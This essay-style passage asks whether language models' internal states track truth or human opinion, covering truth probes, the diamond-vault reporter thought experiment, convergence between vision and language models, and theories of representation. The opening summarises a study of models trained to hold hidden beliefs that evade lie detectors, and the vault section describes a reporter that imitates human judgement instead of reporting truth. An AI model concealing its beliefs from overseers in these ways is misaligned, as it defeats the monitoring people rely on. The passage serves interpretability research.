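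Historical characters have known opinions, but nobody knows what the model playing them believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favored beliefs that show up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

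### Two readers that agree on every label

All of these tests used statements whose truth the researchers knew. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked what happens when people don't know. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that the owners can see only through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal state might contain information about the theft, so the owners want to train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions from that state. They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

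Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the system's internal state represents, while a human simulator predicts what a person looking at the camera would say. Burns and colleagues cite this problem as close to their own, except that Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a solution that holds in the worst case.

Suppose that well-informed people in 1880 label 1,000 statements about tides, capital cities and sums, and get every one right. A direct translator and a human simulator both match all 1,000 labels, so the labels don't favor either. The next statement is "Light waves travel through the luminiferous ether". The direct translator gives "false" because it reads from a system that has modern physics, while the human simulator gives "true" because that is what the labelers would have said.

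If the people label that statement as well, the labels favor the wrong reader. The human simulator now matches 1,001 out of 1,001 and the direct translator 1,000. We can measure the difference in bits, as in the description-length test for probes. If both readers set their confidence as well as possible, the labels cost the human simulator nothing and the direct translator

log₂ 1001 + 1000 × log₂(1001/1000) ≈ 11.4 bits

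If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it takes about 286 bits to specify where the direct translator's answers differ from the labels. Training that balances accuracy against simplicity will then produce the human simulator unless the simulator takes at least 286 more bits to describe than the translator. Collecting more labels of the same quality raises this threshold.

The consistency requirement doesn't distinguish truth from human opinion. People who accept the ether also reject its negation, so a reader that tracks truth and a reader that tracks human opinion both have a loss of 0 on that pair. Editing the activations doesn't reliably distinguish them either. If a model was trained to give answers that people approve of, its output may well depend on a state that tracks approval, so editing that state would also change the output.

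A toy model suggests why a network would learn to sort statements by truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones. It first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, because that made the rest of the text easier to predict. In such text, though, an error that reliable authors share would also appear alongside true statements, so a network trained on writing from 1880 would have no reason to classify the claim that the ether exists as false.

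### Four conditions for belief

One response is to aim for something other than truth. A system can hold a false belief, so a state that fails on the ether might still represent what the system takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that such a state should meet:

1. Accuracy: it is right about matters that we would expect the system to know.
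2. Coherence: it respects logic and probability, for instance by reversing under negation.
3. Uniformity: it represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
4. Use: the system relies on it when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, since many internal structures will be roughly coherent. Uniformity comes in degrees, and it matters because a representation that is uniform across subject areas could be found in one area and used to identify beliefs in another that has no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately depart from several popular accounts of belief, which don't require a believer to have internal representations.

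A direction can meet some of the conditions and fail others. Ying and colleagues edited activations along the directions they had found. Editing along the narrow directions, which work for one kind of truth, raised the model's confidence in correct answers over incorrect ones, while editing along the general direction slightly lowered performance. So the narrow directions meet the condition of use but not that of uniformity, and the general direction seems to do the opposite.

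The conditions also don't exclude a human simulator, a reader that reports what people would believe instead of what is true. People's opinions are accurate on ordinary matters, fairly coherent and available on every subject, and a model trained to win human approval would use them. The simulator would fail only the accuracy condition, and only on questions where the system has better information than people do. To tell whether a reader tracks truth or human opinion, a researcher needs such questions and an independent way to learn their answers.

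### Finding questions on which people are wrong

One remedy is to train a probe on easy questions, where the labels are reliable, and test it on hard ones that careful work has settled. This assumes that truth is the simplest pattern the easy cases share, so a probe that learns the pattern will also work on hard cases. Some transfer results are encouraging. Burns and colleagues found that training on Amazon reviews, one of their easier tasks, gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on other tasks, slightly more than training on each task itself. The Llama-2 probes also transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations.

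Harder questions, however, make a probe's failures difficult to interpret. Poulis and colleagues made questions harder by adding steps, going from one city to counts over five or six, and from one arithmetic operation to three. Probes could then read truth only at later layers, and they generalized much less well after a few added steps. So when a probe fails on a hard question, the model may not have worked out the answer. To rule this out, the researcher needs evidence that the model can solve the question, for example that a probe trained on labelled questions of the same difficulty succeeds.

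A hard question also can't separate truth from human opinion if the people whose opinion the state might follow already know the answer. If ordinary labellers get a medical question wrong and specialists get it right, a probe that answers correctly isn't copying the labellers, but it could be copying the specialists, because the model has read their work too. Questions that the specialists get wrong would rule out a simulator of the specialists, but not a simulator of a better-informed group.

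Facts settled only after the labels were made provide a stronger test, because no group of experts knew the answer at the time. The model's training text must also end before the answers came out, or the later answer is just another opinion the model has read. The old errors in the role-play study don't meet this requirement, so they can separate Darwin's opinion from modern opinion but not modern opinion from truth.

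Suppose most people got 140 of 200 such questions right and 60 wrong. An overall score is not very informative, since a copy of majority opinion would score 70%, so the researcher should look at the 60 questions most people got wrong. If the state is right on 126 of the 140, or 90%, and on 30 of the 60, it must contain something besides majority opinion and noise. A copy of majority opinion with random errors on a tenth of the questions would also be right on about 126 of the 140, but on only about 6 of the 60, give or take 2 or 3. The state could still reflect the views of a well-informed minority, so the researcher should also score the best forecasters of the time on the same 60 questions.

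## Using agreement between separate models as evidence

Few questions have answers that become known only after the labels are made, and many facts will never be labeled. A researcher can still compare one model with another. If a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text arrange the same things in the same way, one explanation is that both learned the arrangement from the world. Regnault could likewise compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature, but instruments that agree may share an error, and so may models.

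### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. The images and sentences in the training data correspond to the shadows. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the idea to early 2023, when larger networks were getting better at many tasks and it was unclear why.

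Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge for three reasons. Fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best available solution, and they tend to favor simple solutions.

They prove a version of this for an idealized world, which is a sequence of events. One network receives a photo of each event and another a caption. Each learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best such network gives observations a and b activations whose product is, up to a constant,

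f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. If each event has exactly one photo and one caption, two captions occur near each other as often as the matching photos do. Both networks therefore end up with the same table of products.

The proof requires that one-to-one pairing, which real data doesn't have. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", an idea that is hard to convey in a photograph. Even in the ideal case, the two networks share a record of which events occur together, which need not include the laws that produce those events.

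### Two ways to score agreement

Researchers compare two networks by how each relates the inputs to one another, because the networks' lists of activations differ in length and order and can't be meaningfully compared entry by entry. They start with a kernel, a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs, K(i, j) = f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ), where f(x) is a network's list of activations for input x.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, subtracts each activation's average before computing the two tables, and then measures how closely the tables match:

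CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √( Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)² )

Shared nearest neighbors is a looser measure. For each input, the researcher lists the k closest inputs in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and averages the fraction that appears on both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose two networks each have a single activation, with these values for six inputs:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
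|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| car | 10 | 20 |
| bus | 11 | 21 |
| rose | 20 | 10 |
| tulip | 21 | 11 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. For k = 2 it is 0.5, because each input's second neighbor differs between the networks. The cat's, for example, is the car in A and the rose in B. With one activation per network, CKA equals the squared correlation, which is 0.25 here. Shuffling the rows of B would give 0.2 on average for both CKA and the k = 1 overlap, so CKA is barely above chance even though the nearest neighbors match perfectly.

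Huh and colleagues mostly measured agreement by shared neighbors. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. The researchers also compared vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images with language models on the images' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models. With k = 10, the highest scores were about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

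### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which a model's size alone raises its score.

Width, the number of activations per layer, affects the CKA two networks would have by chance. If their activations were independent noise spread evenly over d directions, their CKA on n inputs would average about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 activations and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level of shared neighbors is k/(n − 1) at any width.

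Model depth can also inflate the agreement score. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model have 3,200, so the best score from chance alone will usually be higher for the deeper pair.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which image and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and take the score that only 5% of the results exceed as a threshold τ. The corrected score is

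s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. After the correction, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other as they improve, but not on how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations.

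### Neighbors, trees and distances

Even agreement about neighbors may be coarse. With only 1,024 images to choose from, the nearest neighbor of a photo of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of candidates to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of the same kind, such as two language models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. With more candidates, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the comparison instead used the nearest 1% of candidates, the overlap stayed stable, so the two kinds of model do agree on broad categories.

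Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the newer models' own average did.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that Gröger's group changed two things at once. Shared neighbors concern nearby inputs and ignore distances, whereas CKA concerns all inputs and depends on distances. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that appear in both networks' trees. In the example above, A's tree links cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus, bus–rose and rose–tulip, and B's links cat–dog, dog–rose, rose–tulip, tulip–car and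 car–bus. Three of the five links match, for a score of 0.6.

This tree overlap grew with model size after the correction, much as shared neighbors did. The researchers then gave less credit to a shared neighbor or link when the two networks disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% mismatch in length cuts the credit to about 39%, the neighbor score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the growth with size. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on the distances between them.

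*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) disputes part of each of these results. Every spanning tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the six-input example, all three matching links are of this kind, and none of the links between pairs match. In real models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbor links. Other links matched more often than chance, but with no established trend by size. So the tree is weak evidence of agreement across the whole set.

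They attribute the fall that Koepke's group found at least partly to scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbors are much closer when drawn from 15 million inputs than from 1,024. This is a good explanation, but it doesn't refute the group's main conclusion, since two models that agree only at long range agree only coarsely.

A more serious objection to Gröger's group is that the chance level of CKA differs between layers, while the threshold for the best score lies near the highest chance level of any pair of layers. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.5 and would score 0.1 by chance, while some other pair would score 0.45 by chance. The match scores (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.44, when corrected for its own chance level, but only 0.09 when corrected for 0.45. As models grow, the highest chance level can rise faster than the best score, and the correction then turns a rising trend into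 a falling one.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average correlation between model size and the best CKA score with vision models.

| Family | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. This doesn't restore the Platonic hypothesis, because a different way of scaling the activations changed the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00, and two of the families have only three model sizes. Gröger's correction is still a sound test of whether a given best score could be due to chance, but it is a poor way to compare how strongly small and large models agree. Whether distances converge is therefore still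 an open question.

Low similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because two networks may have learned the same thing and still score as different. Shi and colleagues trained simple networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it with a weighted sum. The output weights can undo any invertible linear change to the list, so two networks can reconstruct the input equally well from different lists. Under ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA (a similarity score with a maximum of 1) of 0.99 at any finite amount of data. When training penalized large weights, pairs reliably reached 0.99 with 4,096 or more examples.

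### When agreement is evidence

These corrections all test whether two models agree more than unrelated models would, but not why they agree. A model and an exact copy of it would get a perfect corrected score, but that agreement would be uninformative.

Take two sources that each answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right when they agree is

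p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make errors independently, the answers they agree on are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If the second source copies the first, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence. If it copies on half the questions and answers independently on the rest, the answers they agree on are right 86% of the time (0.72/0.84).

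The physicist Jean Perrin used agreement between independent measurements to argue that atoms exist. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he listed thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They came from the viscosity of gases, the motion of grains suspended in water, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and other phenomena. All lay between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. The methods had little in common, so if molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for the results to be close.

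The four results from suspended grains ranged from about 6.5 to 6.9 × 10²³, closer to one another than to the modern value of Avogadro's number. All four depended on the size of the grains, so an error in that size could have shifted them together. Most of the support for Perrin's conclusion came from agreement between different methods, so four variations on one method were weaker evidence than four different methods would have been.

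Ludwig Wittgenstein described the opposite case in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The copies will agree even if the report is false. Whether truth could consist entirely of some richer kind of agreement is a separate philosophical question.

### How independent the models are

Language models are less independent of one another than Perrin's methods for measuring Avogadro's number were, because they were trained on much of the same text. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families captions of images in the same category, then ranked the distances between the captions in each model's representations. The correlations between the models' rankings were 0.94 to 0.98. We would expect high correlations whether or not the shared training text was accurate. Vision and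 language models agree less, but their agreement is better evidence because they learned from different kinds of data.

Agreement between separate models is not very good evidence that their representations match the world. People decide what to photograph and how to describe it, and Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect the broad agreement they found. One of Huh and colleagues' comparisons shows the effect of shared data directly. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. Some of that agreement disappeared after CLIP was trained further to sort images into categories. Huh and colleagues also point out that model builders share goals and hardware, which could make the models alike for reasons unrelated to reality.

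Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute this to noise, since a model estimates a common word's properties from more examples. Their data fit an error that shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, as ordinary sampling error does. But more examples would also make two models agree on the text's mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether the models are converging on the world or on the text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without some account of what determines a state's content, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for representation.

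Some checks can separate what models learned from what they started with. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. Each network received its images through a different fixed vision model. The researchers measured agreement by how many nearest neighbors the representations shared, first in the vision models' output, then in the networks after one and ten passes through the training data. In most cases agreement fell at first and then recovered. By the tenth pass the networks had not in general become more like their own vision models, so they did not simply inherit the later agreement from them.

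The exception was a network that processed images with ResNet, an older vision design. It stayed unlike the others and was also the worst at most of the tasks, which fits the view that only capable models converge. But the networks shared their training data, goal and the design of the part that made the predictions. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce agreement, but not that the networks reached it from separate lines of evidence.

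Shared mistakes are a more direct test of independence. If two sources are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 40 of 1,000 questions. If the second copies the first half the time, both should be wrong on about 120. Questions with many possible answers work better, because independent errors would seldom produce the same wrong answer. An excess of shared mistakes makes agreement weaker evidence, whether it comes from copying or from questions that are hard for everyone.

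Mapmakers have used this test deliberately, adding a street that doesn't exist to a map so that they can recognize copies of it. A researcher could similarly plant a false statement in one model's training text and look for it in the other model. If both models contain it, their agreement on it can't have come from the world.

Two models that share no mistakes on questions with known answers may still share mistakes on other questions. For example, two models trained on separate libraries from 1880 might make independent errors about capital cities and sums, because those errors would come from different misprints and gaps, but both would still represent the ether as real.

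## What makes a state about the world and not only about text

Suppose that a model trained on a library from 1880 has an internal state that marks "Light waves travel through the ether" as true. The state is wrong if it represents how light travels, but right if it represents what physicists believed at the time or what their books contain. The activations are the same under each interpretation, so a researcher can't count the model's errors without deciding what its states are about.

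The same question arises for the walker on the five-position line, whose position matches the formula (1 plus the Rs minus the Ls) as long as the lists of moves are complete. Suppose the program leaves about one move in a hundred out of its lists. After R R R R R, the formula puts the walker at position 6, which doesn't exist. The program has almost certainly left out an L, so the walker is at 5, and a network that predicts moves well should treat this list like others that end at 5. But if the walker goes R R L and the program omits the L, the list is just R R. Even a very good network will then have the state for position 3 while the walker stands at 2, so its state is wrong about the walker though not about the list.

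### Why a theory of representation must allow for error

Philosophers call what a state represents the state's content. On the simplest account, a state's content is whatever reliably causes it, so a brain state that dogs reliably cause represents dogs. In 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out a flaw in this account. A horse in bad light may cause the same state, which would then represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and so be correct about the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement joined by "or"). *The Concept of Representation in ML*, by Landau and Keren, applies the problem to neural networks.

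For example, suppose the state occurs 1,000 times, 970 times because of a dog and 30 times because of a horse in bad light. The state is right 97% of the time if its content is "dog", and always right if its content is "dog, or horse in bad light". Choosing the content that best fits the state's occurrences therefore means counting its mistakes as correct. Researchers run the same risk when they try many labels on a set of activations and keep the one that a probe predicts best.

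Causal chains also make it hard to say what a state represents. Light reflected from a dog forms an image on the retina, and the image triggers a brain state. Why should the state represent the dog and not the image? For a language model trained only on text, the chain runs from the fact that Paris is the capital of France to people's beliefs, to the sentences they write, and then to the activations. Processing can't add information, so if the fact affects a state only through the text, the state can't carry more information about the fact than about the text. A theory based only on information would therefore never give a reason to say that the state represents the world and not the text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites probing results as compelling evidence that activations carry information about the world. The activations do carry that information, but they carry at least as much about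 the text.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces the question of what connects internal states to the world to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined a learner with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more symbols. Language models compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but what connects those numbers to things is just as unclear. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say a good theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states have content, and help predict what happens when someone changes them.

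### What a state is for

One approach, called teleosemantics, allows for error by tying content to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. On this view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because indicating that thing helped earlier systems succeed. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the approach arrived in the mid-1980s with work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Dretske also proposed a version based on function.

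Papineau's *Teleosemantics* describes monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. On Millikan's analysis, the response determines what the call means. A call means "leopard" because leopards make running up a tree the right response. If a monkey gives that call on seeing an antelope, the call is false, however often antelopes trigger it. By the same reasoning, a state that persisted because it helped an animal deal with dogs represents dogs, and is wrong when a horse triggers it.

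A drawback of this approach is that it makes content depend on the past. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would behave like the original, but on the classical version of teleosemantics its states would have no content, because it has no history of selection. Language models didn't evolve either, so a theory that allowed only biological evolution would imply that their states have no content.

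Nicholas Shea's 2018 version allows other histories. A behavior can persist because of natural selection, because it helps one system survive, or because the system learns from feedback. The behavior then succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped establish it. Shea accepts that the Swampman would start without settled content, but thinks it would gain content as it learned what worked. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) describes Shea's example of a frog that snaps at any small black flying thing. The habit persisted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

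Yetman objects that a good map can lead to reliable failure, which bears on whether a representation must bring success. Shea instead uses success to help decide what the representation is about.

### What training rewards

Williams applies the point about the frog to language models with an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear about the move and nobody retrains the model, so it still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

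Williams uses the model's training to decide which of these tasks it has. Pre-training, the first stage, adjusts the weights by comparing the predicted next token with the actual one. It doesn't penalize a false continuation that matches the text, so it gives the model the task of producing probable text. Many developers then fine-tune the model with human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns their preferences, and its scores become the reward. Williams thinks a model trained this way can acquire the task of answering truthfully, because reviewers reject some answers for being false.

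Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some of a fine-tuned model's states refer to the world. On their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped. The information can be indirect, since people also know about quarks and ancient cities only through books and instruments. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly argues that a causal link through other people's language is not unusual, and that the difficulty is whether a model's functions involve the world.

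*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses the same kind of theory to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It adds that a system can understand things even if its states aren't directed at the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, also denies that fine-tuning is enough to make a model's states about the world, because the model's history of selection gets its connection with the world from the raters.

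The crux is what the reward depends on when truth and opinion differ:

| Training signal | True answer that people think false | False answer that people think true |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Reward if the text contains it | Reward if the text contains it |
| Human ratings | Penalty | Reward |
| Tests run on the model's code | Reward | Penalty |

In the last row, the "answer" is a program that people wrongly expect to work or to fail. The tests can be faulty too, but they don't depend on what reviewers think of the program.

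The middle row supports the 2026 paper. If Poland moved its capital and the raters hadn't heard, they would still prefer "Warsaw". If they believed a false rumor of a move, they would prefer "Kraków" although nothing had changed in Poland. But this argument may prove too much, because it also applies to a pupil whose teacher marks a geography test, and we don't conclude that the pupil's beliefs are about the teacher's opinions. One difference is that the pupil also lives in the world that geography describes. Cojocariu similarly argues that teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals selected for things like feeding and fleeing, not for producing acceptable language.

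Some newer systems are closer to the animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models, trained on images, language and recorded movements, in which some states persist because they help the system choose actions with the right results. Taking in images would not be enough on its own, since a model could still represent only patterns of pixels.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in formal domains such as board games. The faulty lists of the walker's moves illustrate why. Training compares each prediction with the next listed move, which depends on where the walker actually is. A state that tracks the walker's position, correcting for missing moves, therefore leads to better predictions than one that only counts the listed moves. The state can be about the walker even though the same lists would have trained the same network if there had been no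 walker. Similarly, the frog's states are about what it actually ate, even though food pellets would have trained the same frog.

Selection history therefore deals well with the horse in bad light, because horses did not help the state persist. It deals less well with a causal chain in which every link helped. The walker's position caused the list and the list caused the reward, so both help explain why the state persisted. Even Williams's frog example leaves open whether the target is flies or nutritious objects.

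An experimenter could test whether ratings redirect a model's states by fine-tuning two copies of the model, each on ratings from a different group of people, one of which holds a false theory. They would then probe both copies on consequences of the theory that nobody had rated. The nearest existing experiment is the role-play study, in which training on a character's answers moved a truth probe only slightly toward the character's mistakes. But the training in that study used sample answers instead of ratings, and a state can keep the same activations while its function changes.

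### Structure that the system uses

A map represents a city partly because the relations between its marks mirror the relations between the streets. Structural theories explain mental representation similarly, and the standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighboring locations strongly excite each other. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through these connections offline to find the shortest path to a goal.

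Newman's argument against Russell shows how cheap such a correspondence is by itself. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit it, which involves two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the relations in question. Differences in tint between neurons might mirror something in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the tint.
- **Success relevance.** The system must do better at its task because the correspondence holds. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but that wouldn't help it catch flies.

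Some evidence on the first condition comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that language models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular list of numbers to their activations. The researchers took the list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for other countries. This moved the model toward "Beijing" for "China" and toward "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". The edit often raised the right city's rank without making it the top answer, and had no effect in 37% of cases.

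The second condition is harder to establish. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between three models' activations for color words and a standard color space. But words for similar colors may also occur in similar sentences, so the match could be a side effect of the models relying on patterns of words.

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Some countries probably appear in text with their best-known city more often than with their capital, as Australia may with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. A researcher would shift the arrangement of the activations to fit the real capitals better, separately shift it to fit the word pairings better, and see which change improves performance more. Better performance means producing more probable text for a model that has only been pre-trained, and giving more truthful answers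 for one fine-tuned on human feedback.

Even a purely pre-trained model might use the real capitals. To write like someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true capital and then alter the answer.

The closest existing experiment is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who edited the activations of two pre-trained models along directions that a probe had found for latitude and longitude. Moving a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues scored the models on true answers, although pre-training selects for probable ones, and did not test a rival arrangement based on words.

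The scoring gap probably matters little here, since the most probable country after a city's name is nearly always the right one. The lack of a rival explanation to test against is more serious. Places near each other also tend to occur together in text, so an edit that disrupts the map would also disrupt much of this word pattern.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks language models already meet Shea's condition, citing studies in which models performed better when their structure was closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases. These studies are weaker evidence than Williams asks for, because better training could improve both the structure and the performance. Søgaard also distinguishes "weak" reference, to a representation of the world such as images, from "strong" reference, to the world itself, and claims empirical support only for the weak kind.

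### Words that come with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) discusses the words a model produces rather than its internal states. It imagines ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The tracks mean nothing, but Luke has made a claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

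Luke's only information about Peano is the one false sentence he has just read. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever best fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen follow Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in concluding that a word's reference comes from its history in a community of speakers. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

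If so, a model's lack of experience with Peano or with elms doesn't prevent its words from referring to them. Its training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and the histories of those words might carry over to its output. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write competently, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that it is an open question whether a language model belongs to a speech community in the same way.

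In his 2025 reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Gary Ostertag argues that history alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. English speakers' use of "water" traces back to H₂O, which explains why the word doesn't refer to a lookalike liquid on another planet. But every encounter with H₂O was also an encounter with oxygen, so the same history can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this either, because what they mean by "water" varies. They accept the ordinary mixture of isotopes for a warm bath but not for some sensitive experiments.

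Ostertag adds that Kripke required more than a causal chain. Someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If models can have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, Ostertag sees no barrier in principle to their words referring, but he doubts that either condition holds. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the right intentions and that deference can't replace them. Mandelkern and Linzen had already argued that any necessary intention could only be implicit, of the kind we grant to small children.

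The oxygen example shows that history alone does not determine what words are about, whether a person or a model uses them. The requirement of an intention could separate Luke from a chatbot, but it is unclear what evidence would settle whether a chatbot meets it.

A possible test comes from Patrick Butlin's criteria, which Søgaard describes. If a system learns that experts no longer apply a concept to something, it should stop representing that thing under the concept. A researcher could tell a model that botanists have reclassified a tree, then check whether the model's activations and later answers both change. Passing would show that the model defers to experts in practice, but not that it intends to. Mandelkern and Linzen do not propose an experiment.

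Their account helps a researcher choose a standard. By that standard, a researcher should score "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" as a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. The account doesn't establish whether anything inside the model tracks Peano, and Luke himself knows almost nothing about Peano.

### The same activations with different histories

| Source | After pre-training on text | After training on human feedback |
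|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | States may refer to the world in formal domains | Some states refer to the world |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | States represent co-occurrence statistics | States represent human beliefs |
| Williams | Open: the model may exploit the structure of the world or of text | Open, with more reason to expect the world |
| Søgaard | Words and states have at least weak reference | Likewise |
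| Mandelkern and Linzen | Words may refer if the model belongs to a speech community | Likewise |

Søgaard objects to the idea that only models trained on feedback refer to the world. Suppose a pre-trained model is so good that fine-tuning it on feedback leaves every weight unchanged. The "fine-tuned" model is then identical to the original, yet on this view its states would refer and the original's would not. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people copied both models, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, depending on which model they came from.

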